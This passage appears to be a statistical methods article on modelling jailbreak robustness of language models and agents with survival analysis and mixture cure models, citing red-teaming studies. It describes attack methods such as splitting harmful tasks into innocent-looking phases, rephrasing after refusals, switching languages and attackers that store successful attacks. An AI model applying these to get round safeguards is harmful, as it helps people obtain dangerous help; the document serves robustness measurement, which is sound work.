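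The restricted mean depends only on attempts up to τ, so it needs no assumption about what happens later, but it also can't be used to detect an immune fraction. If half of the prompts break on the first attempt and half are immune, RM(50) is 25.5. It is almost the same if no prompts are immune and every attempt has a 3.1 percent chance of success.

### Ten repeats on three small models

Topol drew Kaplan-Meier curves for three small open-weight models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). The prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 20 each from general harm, illegal activities and misinformation. Each model received each prompt word for word until the first break or the tenth try. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers and counted a break if the model fulfilled the request or supplied specific steps towards it. On a separate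 set of 749 answers, its verdicts matched human labels 76.5 percent of the time, so some of the recorded breaks and survivals are probably errors.

| Model | Broken by attempt 5 | Broken by attempt 10 | Ŝ(5) | Ŝ(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly the weakest. Its curve differed from each of the others (p < 0.0001) in a log-rank test, which compares the breaks observed on each model with the number expected if the curves were the same. Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.48). Within general harm, Qwen had no breaks and Llama had four (p = 0.037), but that was one of nine comparisons by category, and the difference would not be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

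Topol also lists a "median time-to-jailbreak" of 2 attempts for Llama, 2 for Phi-3 Mini and 6 for Qwen. These can only be medians among the prompts that broke. Llama's survival curve has no median within ten attempts because 90 percent of its prompts remained unbroken, and Phi-3 Mini's median lies between 6 and 10. The published medians make Llama and Phi-3 Mini look equally quick to break, although five times as many prompts broke for Phi-3 Mini.

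The hazard for Phi-3 Mini falls over the ten attempts. The paper identifies the first six as a window in which safeguards weaken, and it suggests context resets as a defense. If every repeat started a new conversation, which appears to be the intended protocol, a reset would change nothing, and the falling hazard would again reflect only the easy prompts breaking first.

The curves also can't show whether survival levels off. Ten failures in a row on a prompt rule out only per-attempt success rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Qwen's results fit a model in which no prompt is immune and every attempt has a 0.7 percent chance of success, which predicts survival of 0.97 after five attempts and 0.93 after ten. The results fit about as well if 90 percent of prompts are immune and each attempt on the rest has a 10 percent chance of success, which predicts 0.96 and 0.93. After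 1,000 attempts per prompt, about 0.1 percent of prompts would remain unbroken under the first model and 90 percent under the second.

Phi-3 Mini's curve seems to flatten, with 26 breaks in the first five attempts and five in the next five. But a set with no immune prompts could produce the same curve if 45 percent of the prompts had a 35 percent chance of breaking on each attempt and the rest had a 1.3 percent chance. Survival would then be 57 percent after five attempts, 49 percent after ten and under 0.1 percent after 500. By contrast, Biroli used budgets of around 10,000 attempts and broke most prompts, but not all.

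### What "informative" censoring means

Topol calls the censoring in this test "informative" because a prompt that survives ten attempts provides evidence of robustness. The word has a different meaning in survival analysis. Clark and colleagues define censoring as noninformative if the people who leave a study at a given point are as likely to have the event later as those who stay. Otherwise, censoring is informative and the standard methods are invalid. This happens, for instance, when patients withdraw because they are getting worse.

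When a prompt survives ten attempts and is then censored, the Kaplan-Meier formula uses that information by counting the prompt in n_k for all ten. The reason for stopping must not provide any further information about whether or when the prompt would have broken. Topol's design meets this condition because testing stopped at the same point for every unbroken prompt. The paper's limitations section correctly states this assumption as "non-informative censoring".

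### First jailbreaks of tool-using agents

Talokar and colleagues applied the same tools to agents, language models that can act through software such as search engines or file systems. Their attacker, called STING, splits a harmful task into innocent-looking phases. A strategist model writes the plans, and an attacker model pursues each one for up to ten turns, rephrasing when the agent refuses. An attack counts as a jailbreak only if the agent completes every phase. They measure effort as the number of plans tried, up to ten. The test set has 176 prompts, covering 44 harmful behaviors worded four ways each.

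Their summary measure, restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), is the area under the opposite curve, the share of prompts broken:

RMJD(S) = [1 − Ŝ(1)] + [1 − Ŝ(2)] + … + [1 − Ŝ(S)]

where S is the maximum number of plans. With S = 10, a prompt that breaks on the first plan contributes 10, one that breaks on the tenth contributes 1, and an unbroken prompt contributes nothing. A higher average means that the agent breaks sooner or more often.

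In English, ten plans broke about 85 percent of the prompts on Qwen3-Next, 68 percent on DeepSeek-V3.2, 60 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, 44 percent on GPT-5.1 and 29 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five agents rank in the same order at every number of plans from one to ten, and RMJD gives that order too, so it adds little here. It would be more useful for agents whose curves cross or end at similar levels.

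The published intervals are too narrow. For Qwen3-Next, the margin is 5.1 percentage points either way, about what 176 independent prompts would give. But the 176 prompts are four wordings each of 44 behaviors, and wordings of the same behavior are likely to break or survive together. If they always did, there would be only 44 independent units and the margin would double. Resampling whole behaviors, with all four wordings, would give a fairer interval.

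Talokar and colleagues also compared the hazard in six other languages with that in English, using a regression that gave each behavior its own baseline. Gemini 3 Flash broke more readily in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Qwen3-Next broke less readily in Hindi and Telugu, and its hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the English one. In the transcripts, this seemed to be mainly because the model used its tools clumsily, not because it refused. It may have survived some of those prompts because it was willing but failed to do the task, and a more capable successor might break on them.

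On GPT-5.1, 56 percent of prompts stayed unbroken in English, but only 23 percent stayed unbroken in all seven languages. On Qwen3-Next, two of the 176 prompts survived in all seven. Part of the drop comes from making seven times as many attempts, but most of the apparent plateau on GPT-5.1 still disappeared once the attacker could change language.

### Testers who give up on hard targets

Talokar and colleagues stopped testing a prompt only when they got a jailbreak or reached the limit of ten plans. Human testers often give up sooner on a prompt that keeps producing the same refusal. The Kaplan-Meier formula assumes that these abandoned prompts would have broken at the same rate as those still under test. They were probably harder to break, so the curve ends too low and understates the share of immune prompts.

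The error can be large. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts are immune and always draw a curt refusal, while the other 60 each have a 10 percent chance of breaking on each attempt. After five attempts, about 35 of those 60 are still unbroken. The tester then stops testing 30 of the 40 prompts that drew curt refusals and continues the other unbroken prompts to 50 attempts. True survival after 50 attempts is 40 percent, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 17 percent.

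The simplest remedy is to fix the budget in advance and spend it on every unbroken unit. If some testers have already quit, an analyst may be able to repair the curve with inverse-probability-of-censoring weights, which weight each remaining unit by one divided by its chance of remaining. In the example, 10 of the 40 prompts with curt refusals stayed in the test, so each gets a weight of 4, and the estimate returns to 40 percent. If the tester had dropped all 40, this correction would be impossible because none would remain to weight. The method requires every unit to have some chance of staying under observation long enough, an assumption that *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) states explicitly when it uses such weights to predict agents' costs under a limited budget.

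In practice, the decision to quit depends on more than one signal. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises looking first for factors that predict dropout, then checking whether they also predict the event. To turn these factors into weights, *Constructing optimal dynamic monitoring and treatment regimes* (2025) pools all time points into one logistic regression that estimates the chance of dropping out at each time point. Jailbreak data would have one row per attempt, with signals such as the type of refusal and the number of near misses so far. Multiplying the chances of continuing at each attempt gives the chance that the unit is still under test.

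The weights correct only for signals in the log, so a tester's unrecorded hunch will still bias the curve. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) warns that as histories grow longer, the model of who drops out becomes easier to get wrong, and some kinds of history have almost no cases that continue. For example, testers may almost never continue with a prompt after 500 flat refusals.

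### Moving the budget to promising targets

A manager who shifts spare attempts towards prompts with near misses creates the same bias, even if no one gives up. The prompts that get the most attempts are then mostly ones that were likely to break, so the end of the curve is again too low.

The manager can keep most of the benefit by using a lottery. Every near miss could always get another 100 attempts, while every other unbroken prompt has a one in four chance of getting them. Because the manager set the odds, the weights are exactly 1 and 4, and nobody has to estimate them afterwards. Davidov and colleagues use designs of this kind, drawing each prompt's stopping point at random, either independently of the prompt or by a rule that takes the prompt into account. They caution that under the simplest version, few prompts may get far enough and the weights become very large. Giving every prompt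 a minimum chance limits the weights but uses more attempts on prompts that look hopeless.

### Safeguards that change during the test

A patch can create a plateau in the survival curve even when no prompt is immune. If every prompt has a 2 percent chance of breaking on each attempt until the provider installs a new filter after attempt 50, and a 0.1 percent chance from then on, survival is 36 percent at attempt 50 and 35 percent at attempt 100. The curve looks as though about a third of the prompts were immune.

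The distortion is harder to see if testers start on different prompts at different times. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* describes a similar problem among patients with kidney failure. Those who joined the register later had shorter follow-up but better prospects, because transplants had improved, so the usual curve for all patients together was biased. In a jailbreak test, prompts first tested after a patch would likewise have less follow-up and be harder to break, so the far end of the pooled curve would mainly reflect the old safeguards.

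Testers who control the system can freeze it until the test ends. Otherwise, they should censor every unbroken unit at the patch and draw a separate curve for the new version, starting again from attempt one. The new test has to include the prompts that broke on the old version, or it will cover only the hard ones. If restarting costs too much, an analyst can add the safeguard version to a regression for the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* gives a suitable form,

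log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx

where α_t sets the baseline for each attempt number. If x switches from 0 to 1 at the patch, β measures how much the patch changed the log-odds of a break. The estimate depends on having some prompts at the same attempt number before and after the patch. If the patch arrived at attempt 50 for every prompt, α_t and β would be impossible to separate.

### Attackers who learn

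An attacker that revises its prompt after each refusal is learning, but this does not distort the curve if the attacker starts afresh on every unit, because the revisions are then part of the attack family. Learning does distort the curve when it carries over from one unit to the next, because later units then face a stronger attacker than earlier ones. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) presents an automated attacker of this kind, which begins with an empty memory and stores each successful attack for use on later cases. For one of its two test sets, the main results come from separate runs for each risk category, each starting with an empty memory, and an appendix reports a run with the cases in shuffled order.

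Clearing the attacker's memory before every unit gives a survival curve for an attacker of fixed skill. If the threat includes attackers who learn from experience, the tester can let experience accumulate but should randomize the order of the units and record each one's position. Random order keeps the added experience from systematically favoring one type of prompt, and the tester can include position in the hazard regression to estimate how much the attacker improved.

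Human attackers remember their earlier attempts, so tests with them have to rely on randomization. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. The organizers randomized the order of the levels, didn't tell the red-teamers which level they faced, and rotated people between batches. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Blinding and rotation make it unlikely that practice explains the gap, but the averages leave out any sessions that ended without a successful attack. To draw a survival curve, the organizers would also need to know how many attempts each red-teamer made in each unsuccessful session and why it ended.

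## Fitting a mixture cure model to jailbreak records

A Kaplan-Meier curve ends where the testing ended, so estimating the immune fraction π also requires an assumption about what further attempts would have done. In a mixture cure model, that assumption is the latency distribution, which describes how much effort susceptible prompts take to break. The analyst chooses its shape, fits it to the recorded breaks, and calculates how many susceptible prompts should still be unbroken when testing ends. The other unbroken prompts count as immune. The estimate of π therefore depends on the chosen shape. In the worked example below, three common choices give estimates of 39, 31 and 22 percent for the same 200 prompts.

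### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknown parameters. Let t_i be the number of attempts that prompt i received. If the prompt broke on the last of them, it was susceptible, and it contributes

(1 − π) f_u(t_i), where f_u(t) = S_u(t − 1) − S_u(t)

is the probability that a susceptible prompt first breaks on attempt t. If the prompt is still unbroken, it contributes S(t_i), which in a mixture cure model is

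π + (1 − π) S_u(t_i)

The analyst multiplies the contributions of all the prompts and chooses the values of π and the latency parameters that maximize the product. If the log records only that a prompt broke after attempt a and no later than attempt b, as with a batch sent in parallel, the prompt contributes (1 − π)[S_u(a) − S_u(b)].

This product is valid only if the prompts are independent and the decision to stop testing did not depend on how close a prompt was to breaking. Delhelle and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models*, drop the second condition. They model the event time and the stopping time jointly, and estimate the link between them along with the cured share. They prove that this can work if the analyst specifies a parametric form for every part of the model, but they describe the link and the cured share as masking each other.

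### Expectation-maximization

A general-purpose optimizer can maximize the likelihood directly, but many programs use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm instead. If we knew which survivors were immune, π would be their share of all prompts, and we could fit the latency distribution to the rest. Since we don't, EM alternates between estimating which survivors are immune and refitting the model.

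In the expectation step, the analyst calculates w_i, the probability that prompt i is susceptible given its record and the current parameter values. For a broken prompt, w_i = 1. For an unbroken one, it is one minus the probability of immunity from Bayes' rule:

w_i = (1 − π) S_u(t_i) / [π + (1 − π) S_u(t_i)]

In the maximization step, each unbroken prompt counts as a fraction w_i of a susceptible prompt. With n prompts, the new immune fraction is

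π = 1 − (w_1 + … + w_n) / n

With a geometric latency, where every susceptible prompt has the same per-attempt success rate p, the new rate is the number of breaks divided by the weighted number of attempts:

p = breaks / (w_1 t_1 + … + w_n t_n)

The two steps repeat until the values stop changing.

In the first ten-prompt example, six prompts were broken in a total of 39 attempts, and four remained unbroken after 50 attempts each. The EM iterations below start from π = 0.2 and p = 0.05.

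| Round | w for each unbroken prompt | New π | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.31 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.38 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.40 | 0.154 |

In round 1, the four survivors together count as about 0.94 of a susceptible prompt, with 47 failed attempts. As the estimated success rate rises, a susceptible prompt becomes less likely to survive 50 attempts, so the survivors' weights shrink and π settles at 0.40.

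Convergence doesn't guarantee that the algorithm has found the best values. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood inference for cure models*, warn that an optimizer can return a finite answer even when the likelihood has no maximum. This can happen in their own model, where the range of possible event times depends on the parameters. They start from the best of 2,000 candidate parameter sets and recommend comparing several starts. Delhelle and Van Keilegom get starting values by fitting the latency distribution to the observed events alone and setting the susceptible share to the proportion of units whose recorded time is no later than the last observed event. They then run the optimizer from these values and from nine random variations of them.

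EM treats the weights as known in each maximization step, so standard errors from that step are too small. Wang and colleagues instead calculate standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood of the recorded data, which accounts for uncertainty about which subjects are immune.

### Choosing a latency distribution

| Latency | S_u(t) | Hazard among susceptible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | (1 − p)^t | Constant |
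| Weibull | exp[−(t/λ)^k] | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
| Log-normal | 1 − Φ[(ln t − μ)/σ] | Rises to a peak, then falls |

In the Weibull formula, λ is the scale parameter for effort, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with effort. In the log-normal formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of effort, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Both distributions were designed for continuous time, but evaluating S_u only at whole numbers of attempts turns them into distributions over attempts.

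The geometric distribution is correct if attempts are independent and every susceptible prompt is equally easy to break. A single prompt may come close to meeting these conditions under random rewording, but the pooled hazard for a set of prompts usually falls as attempts accumulate. Biroli drew 10,000 random variants of each prompt and used the number that succeeded to calculate the chance of surviving any smaller budget. The survival curve for the whole set became exponential, the continuous equivalent of geometric, only at budgets so large that the single hardest prompt dominated it. This happened later for larger sets.

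A Weibull distribution with k below 1 has a falling hazard. A value above 1 would suit an attacker that becomes more likely to succeed as it learns from each refusal. The log-normal hazard can also rise at first, but it eventually falls faster than a Weibull hazard. Some susceptible prompts then take so long to break that they look the same as immune ones within any realistic budget.

More flexible distributions still require an assumption about what happens after the last observation. *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (2025) divides time into intervals and estimates a separate constant hazard for each, but this gives no information about the hazard after the last observation. Other methods assume no shape for the latency distribution. Amico and Van Keilegom explain that these usually need a "zero-tail constraint", which treats every unit censored after the last event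 as cured. The estimate of π is then essentially the height of the Kaplan-Meier plateau, and they warn that it may be too high. One alternative they describe attaches an exponential or Weibull tail after the last event, which again requires assuming a shape.

### A worked example with 200 prompts

In this artificial example, a tester makes up to 100 attempts on each of 200 prompts. Of the 200 prompts, 58 first break in attempts 1–10, 46 in attempts 11–50 and 17 in attempts 51–100, while 79 remain unbroken. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still unbroken after 100 attempts is therefore 79/200, or 39.5 percent.

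With the geometric latency, the likelihood is highest at p = 0.045 and π = 0.389. The three-parameter Weibull model is easier to solve by hand, because it can match the cumulative share of broken prompts at all three points:

(1 − π)[1 − S_u(10)] = 58/200

(1 − π)[1 − S_u(50)] = 104/200

(1 − π)[1 − S_u(100)] = 121/200

The solution is k = 0.589, λ = 27.7 and π = 0.313. With a log-normal latency, the same equations give σ = 2.13, π = 0.219 and a median of 20 attempts among susceptible prompts.

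| | Breaks in 1–10 | Breaks in 11–50 | Breaks in 51–100 | Unbroken | Immune fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 58 | 46 | 17 | 79 | |
| Geometric | 45.1 | 64.9 | 11.0 | 79.0 | 39% |
| Weibull | 58.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 79.0 | 31% |
| Log-normal | 58.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 79.0 | 22% |

The geometric model fits badly. It predicts too few breaks at the start, too many in the middle and too few at the end, as expected when a single success rate has to describe both easy and hard prompts. Under the Weibull fit, a susceptible prompt has a 13 percent chance of breaking on the first attempt. If all earlier attempts have failed, the chance is 3.2 percent on the tenth attempt and 1.2 percent on the hundredth.

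The models also give different estimates of how many of the 79 survivors are immune and how many are only slow to break. The estimates are 78 immune and 1 slow under the geometric fit, 63 and 16 under the Weibull, and 44 and 35 under the log-normal. The first 100 attempts don't favor the Weibull over the log-normal, and even a model with no immune prompts can come close to the observed counts.

The perfect fit of the Weibull and log-normal models is little evidence for either one. The four counts must add up to 200, so only three can vary freely, and each model has three parameters. An exact match shows only that some parameter values reproduce the counts. To test either model, the analyst would need the exact attempt number of each break, or at least more intervals.

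The standard error of π is about 3.5 percentage points for the geometric fit and 9 points for the Weibull fit. The geometric model's 95 percent interval runs from 32 to 46 percent and excludes both other estimates. The interval looks precise because it accounts for random variation between samples of prompts but not for uncertainty about the latency distribution.

### Covariates

A tester may want to know whether immunity depends on the type of harm, the length of the prompt or the model's safeguards. In a mixture cure model, such explanatory variables, or covariates, can affect whether a prompt is immune, how quickly it breaks if it isn't, or both. The usual model for immunity is a logistic regression,

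log[π_i / (1 − π_i)] = γ_0 + γ_1 x_i

where x_i is the value of the covariate for prompt i, and exp(γ_1) is the factor by which the odds of immunity change when x rises by one. For the latency, *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (2025) describes the proportional hazards form as a common choice. It can be written as

S_u(t | z) = S_0(t)^exp(βz)

where S_0 is the survival function of susceptible units with z = 0. Raising z by one multiplies the hazard by exp(β) in continuous time, and by roughly that factor per attempt when the chance of a break is small. The alternative is an accelerated failure time model, log T = βz + ε, in which the same change multiplies the effort itself by exp(β). Niu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal semiparametric accelerated failure time cure model for clustered survival data*, find this form easier to interpret. It would suit a claim such as "this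 safeguard doubles the number of attempts needed".

Amico and Van Keilegom illustrate the two kinds of effect with 286 breast cancer patients, where the event was the spread of cancer to a distant part of the body. Each extra year of age lowered the odds of ever having the event by about 4 percent but had no significant effect on its timing. Estrogen receptors in the tumor had no significant effect on whether a patient would ever have the event, but among susceptible patients, those whose tumors had receptors had a hazard 2.8 times lower.

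Making some prompts immune and lowering the success rate per attempt can produce the same result in a short test, and only a longer test would distinguish them. Suppose no prompts are immune and every attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, so that 13 percent of prompts survive 100 attempts. A filter that makes 30 percent of prompts immune raises that share to 39 percent. Extra safety training that cuts the success rate to 0.93 percent, without making any prompt immune, also raises it to 39 percent.

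Each covariate that enters both parts of the model adds two parameters. Wang and colleagues fitted a cure model with four covariates in each part to data on 223 smokers who had tried to quit. The model had 12 parameters, but only 65 of the smokers had relapsed. Jailbreak tests with few breaks will support even fewer covariates.

Programs and papers also differ in which outcome the logistic regression predicts. flexsurvcure's *Parametric Cure Models* uses it for the cured share, whereas Amico and Van Keilegom use it for the probability of being susceptible, so the same effect will have opposite signs in the two outputs.

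### Prompts tested on the same model

If the 200 records came from putting 20 prompts to each of ten models, they would probably not be independent, because a well-defended model might have mostly immune prompts and a weak one hardly any. If the correlation in immunity between two prompts on the same model were 0.2, the standard formula for clustered samples gives a variance for the estimated share that is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. The 200 records would then carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the standard error in the geometric fit would rise from 3.5 to nearly 8 percentage points.

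Niu and colleagues extend the mixture cure model to clustered data, such as patients from the same hospital. They model the correlation between cure statuses within a cluster separately from the correlation between the event times of its susceptible members. They estimate standard errors with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. A jailbreak analyst could likewise resample whole models.

This works best with many clusters. Niu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 60 or 100 clusters, far more than the number of models in a typical jailbreak study. With three or four models, resampling them gives little information about models in general, so it is safer to estimate a separate π for each and limit the conclusions to those models. Prompts can also form clusters, because a request that is immune on one model may well be immune on another. If the same 20 prompts went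 to all ten models, resampling the models alone would not account for this, so the analyst should resample the prompts too.

### Software

*Flexible Parametric Cure Models* (Amdahl, 2025) documents flexsurvcure, an R package that fits mixture cure models with a choice of latency distributions. According to the developer's page, the exponential, Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic distributions seem reliable, but the more flexible generalized gamma and generalized F may not be. Another R package, smcure, which Amico and Van Keilegom used for the breast cancer data, combines a logistic model for the incidence with a proportional hazards model whose baseline hazard has no assumed shape. In Python, lifelines' *MixtureCureFitter* handles data without covariates and lets the user choose the latency distribution. Stata's *Mixture cure models for survival data* shows how to fit a cure model in that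 program, with covariates for both immunity and the hazard.

These tools are mainly built for continuous time, which can distort the results when many prompts break in the first few attempts. A continuous model scores a break at attempt 1 by the probability density at t = 1, when it should use the probability of breaking between 0 and 1. For the Weibull fit above, the density is 0.072 and the probability is 0.132, so the model would score first-attempt breaks as just over half as likely as they are. An analyst can avoid this by coding the discrete likelihood, which takes only a few lines, and passing it to a general-purpose optimizer.

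### Testing the latency distribution

The simplest check for grouped counts is a chi-square test, which divides each squared difference between recorded and fitted counts by the fitted count and adds up the results. The total for the geometric fit is 12.5. Four counts with a fixed sum and two fitted parameters leave one degree of freedom, so a total at least this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000 if the model were correct. The Weibull and log-normal fits leave no degrees of freedom, so the test can't be applied to them.

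With exact attempt numbers, an analyst can use a more sensitive test. Geerdens, Janssen and Van Keilegom, in *Goodness-of-fit test for a parametric survival function with cure fraction*, set π to the height of the Kaplan-Meier curve after the last event and rescale the curve so that it describes only the susceptible units:

Ŝ_u(t) = [Ŝ(t) − π] / (1 − π)

They keep π at that value, fit the chosen latency distribution by maximum likelihood, and add up the squared gaps between the two curves at all the observed times. To judge whether the total is too large, they simulate many data sets from the fitted model, with the same sample size and similar censoring, and repeat the whole procedure on each. The p-value is the share of simulated totals at least as large as the real one. The method assumes continuous event times, so an analyst with many ties at the same attempt number should simulate whole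 attempt numbers instead.

The test is better at detecting a wrong distribution when the sample is large, many units are susceptible and the plateau is long. Geerdens and colleagues simulated data from a Weibull distribution and fitted a Gompertz distribution, whose hazard changes exponentially with time. When 75 percent of units were susceptible and the plateau was long, the test at the 5 percent level rejected the Gompertz in 43 percent of samples of 150 units and 91 percent of samples of 500. When only 25 percent were susceptible and the plateau was short, the rates fell to 5 and 16 percent. With 150 units, the test therefore rejected the wrong distribution no more often than it would be expected to reject a correct one. A model with strong safeguards would produce this kind of data, with few breaks, some of them close to the end of testing.

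Several distributions can pass the test on the same data. Geerdens and colleagues examined 137 leukemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 42 relapsed. The Weibull, Gompertz and log-normal distributions all passed at the 5 percent level, and only the uniform distribution failed. All three had the same cured share, 62.5 percent, because the method set it at the plateau before testing. In a second data set, 239 of 289 people treated for drug use relapsed, and only the Weibull passed.

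The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a high likelihood and penalizes extra parameters, has similar limits. For the 200 prompts, the Weibull's AIC is about 10 points better than the geometric's, which is strong evidence for the Weibull. But the Weibull and log-normal fits have the same AIC, because they have the same likelihood and number of parameters, even though their immune fractions differ by 9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues add that when the candidate models all have the same number of parameters, AIC and two related criteria always rank them in the same order, so agreement among the three is not extra evidence.

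Residuals, which compare each unit's record with the model's prediction, are better at finding errors in the latency distribution than in the model for immunity. Amico and Van Keilegom report that Cox-Snell residuals, a common type, have difficulty detecting a misspecified model for immunity. Martingale residuals for the whole model are insensitive to the effects of covariates on the probability of immunity.

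All these checks compare the model with breaks the tester has already seen, but π depends on how many would come later. Two latency distributions can predict the same breaks through the hundredth attempt and still imply different numbers of susceptible prompts left unbroken. For this reason, *General Population Mortality Adjustment in Survival Extrapolation of Cancer Trials* advises caution when interpreting a cure fraction, even for cancer patients.

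Even with a single latency distribution, quite different immune fractions can fit the data acceptably. With a Weibull distribution, the estimated immune fraction is 31 percent when π is free to vary. If the analyst instead fixes π at 39.5 percent for the 200 prompts, as the method of Geerdens and colleagues would, the best-fitting Weibull predicts about 54, 46 and 14 breaks in the three intervals and 86 unbroken prompts. A chi-square test does not reject this fit (p is about 0.2).

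## Why the same records fit with and without immune prompts

The 200 prompts gave an immune fraction of 39, 31 or 22 percent, depending on the latency distribution. Testing more prompts would rule out some distributions but wouldn't determine π. With 100 attempts on each of a million prompts, an analyst would know the survival curve almost exactly up to attempt 100 but have no records after that. This is an identifiability problem. Jacobs (2023), in *Identifiability of cure models in a competing risk framework*, calls a model identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different distributions of the data. If two values of π lead to the same distribution, more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

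### Any immune fraction up to the plateau

Suppose testing stops after τ attempts on every unbroken prompt, and S(t) is the true share still unbroken after t attempts. Pick any π from 0 to S(τ), as long as it is below 1, and define

S_u(t) = [S(t) − π] / (1 − π) for t ≤ τ

This function starts at 1, because S(0) = 1. It never rises, because S(t) never rises, and it doesn't go below zero before τ, because S(t) is at least S(τ) and therefore at least π. It is thus a valid survival function for susceptible prompts up to τ. After τ there are no records to contradict, so it can fall to zero along any path. Putting it into the mixture formula gives

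π + (1 − π) S_u(t) = π + S(t) − π = S(t)

The population curve S is the same for every immune fraction π from 0 to S(τ). The likelihood is also the same, because a prompt that breaks on attempt t contributes S(t − 1) − S(t), an unbroken prompt contributes S(τ), and neither term depends on π except through S. π cannot exceed S(τ), because every immune prompt remains unbroken after τ attempts.

For the 200 prompts, τ is 100, and the recorded survival was 71 percent after 10 attempts, 48 percent after 50 and 39.5 percent after 100. Every row of this table reproduces those three figures exactly.

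| Immune fraction | S_u(10) | S_u(50) | S_u(100) | Immune survivors | Slow survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0 | 79 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 20 | 59 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 40 | 39 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 60 | 19 |
| 39.5% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0 | 79 | 0 |

Without an assumption about the latency distribution, the records give only an upper limit on the immune fraction. Allowing for sampling error, the 95 percent upper limit is about 45 percent. The lower limit is zero and would stay there with any number of prompts.

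The zero-tail constraint sets π at the height of the plateau, which is the top of this range. Maller and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Laska and Meisner that treats this choice as a convention. When the longest observation is censored and the latency has no assumed shape, many values of the susceptible share maximize the likelihood. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, warn that if the latency distribution has a long tail, the curve can appear to level off well before it reaches its true limit.

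### What the theorems require

The table is consistent with proofs that many cure models are identifiable, because statisticians use "identifiable" in two senses. *Identifiability of cure models revisited* (Hanin and Huang, 2014) studies the weaker sense, in which a model is identifiable if no two combinations of π and S_u give the same S(t) at every t from zero to infinity. This is easy to satisfy for a single set of prompts, because anyone who could see the whole curve could read π off its final height. In the stronger sense, the analyst must be able to recover the parameters from censored data.

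Covariates make the problem harder, because the immune fraction can then differ between types of prompt. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001), in *Identifiability of cure models*, found that the mixture cure model is identifiable except in one case, where the latency is the same for all units and the immune fraction can vary with a covariate in any way at all. A test that stops at τ shows what goes wrong. The share of type x prompts broken by attempt t is a product,

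[1 − π(x)] × [1 − S_u(t)]

so an analyst can raise one factor and lower the other without changing the result. Suppose that 20 percent of fraud requests and 60 percent of weapons requests are immune, and that 80 percent of the susceptible prompts of each type break during the test. Then 64 percent of the fraud requests and 32 percent of the weapons requests break. The same would happen if 36 and 68 percent were immune and every susceptible prompt broke. The records do show that fraud requests are twice as likely to be susceptible, but not how many of either type are immune. *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* reaches a similar conclusion (2013) for the promotion time model, a cure model that doesn't divide the population into two groups. If follow-up is too short and no covariate appears in both parts of that model, only the effects of the covariates are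 identifiable.

A logistic regression for immunity removes the exception in some cases. With two categories it changes nothing, because a logistic model can fit any two immune fractions. With a numerical covariate such as prompt length, only one version fits, because multiplying a logistic curve by a constant gives a curve that is no longer logistic. But the estimated level of π then depends on the exact curvature of the logistic function, and analysts usually choose that function for convenience.

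Amico and Van Keilegom report that some proofs before Hanin and Huang's contained mistakes and that others didn't cover the general case. According to Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, Hanin and Huang later showed that mixture cure models with Weibull, log-logistic, gamma or log-normal latency are identifiable in the weaker sense if the latency family is itself identifiable. That result doesn't involve censoring.

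*A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom, 2022) gives sufficient conditions for identifying the common model that combines logistic regression for immunity with proportional hazards for the latency, with a baseline hazard of any shape.

| Condition | What it would mean in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| The probability of immunity is strictly between 0 and 1 for every type of unit | No type of prompt is entirely immune or entirely breakable |
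| Susceptible units have a largest possible event time, τ₀ | Every susceptible prompt breaks by some fixed attempt number |
| Every type of unit has some chance of follow-up beyond τ₀ | Testers take some unbroken prompts of every type past that number |
| The covariates vary, and none is redundant | Prompts differ in, say, length and category, and neither determines the other |

Red-teamers can meet the last condition by choosing a varied set of prompts, and they can meet the follow-up condition if τ₀ exists and they can run enough attempts to reach it. For a finite list of templates with deterministic output, τ₀ is the length of the list. With random attempts, τ₀ doesn't exist, because a prompt with a fixed per-attempt success rate p survives t attempts with probability (1 − p)^t, which is above zero for every t unless p is 1.

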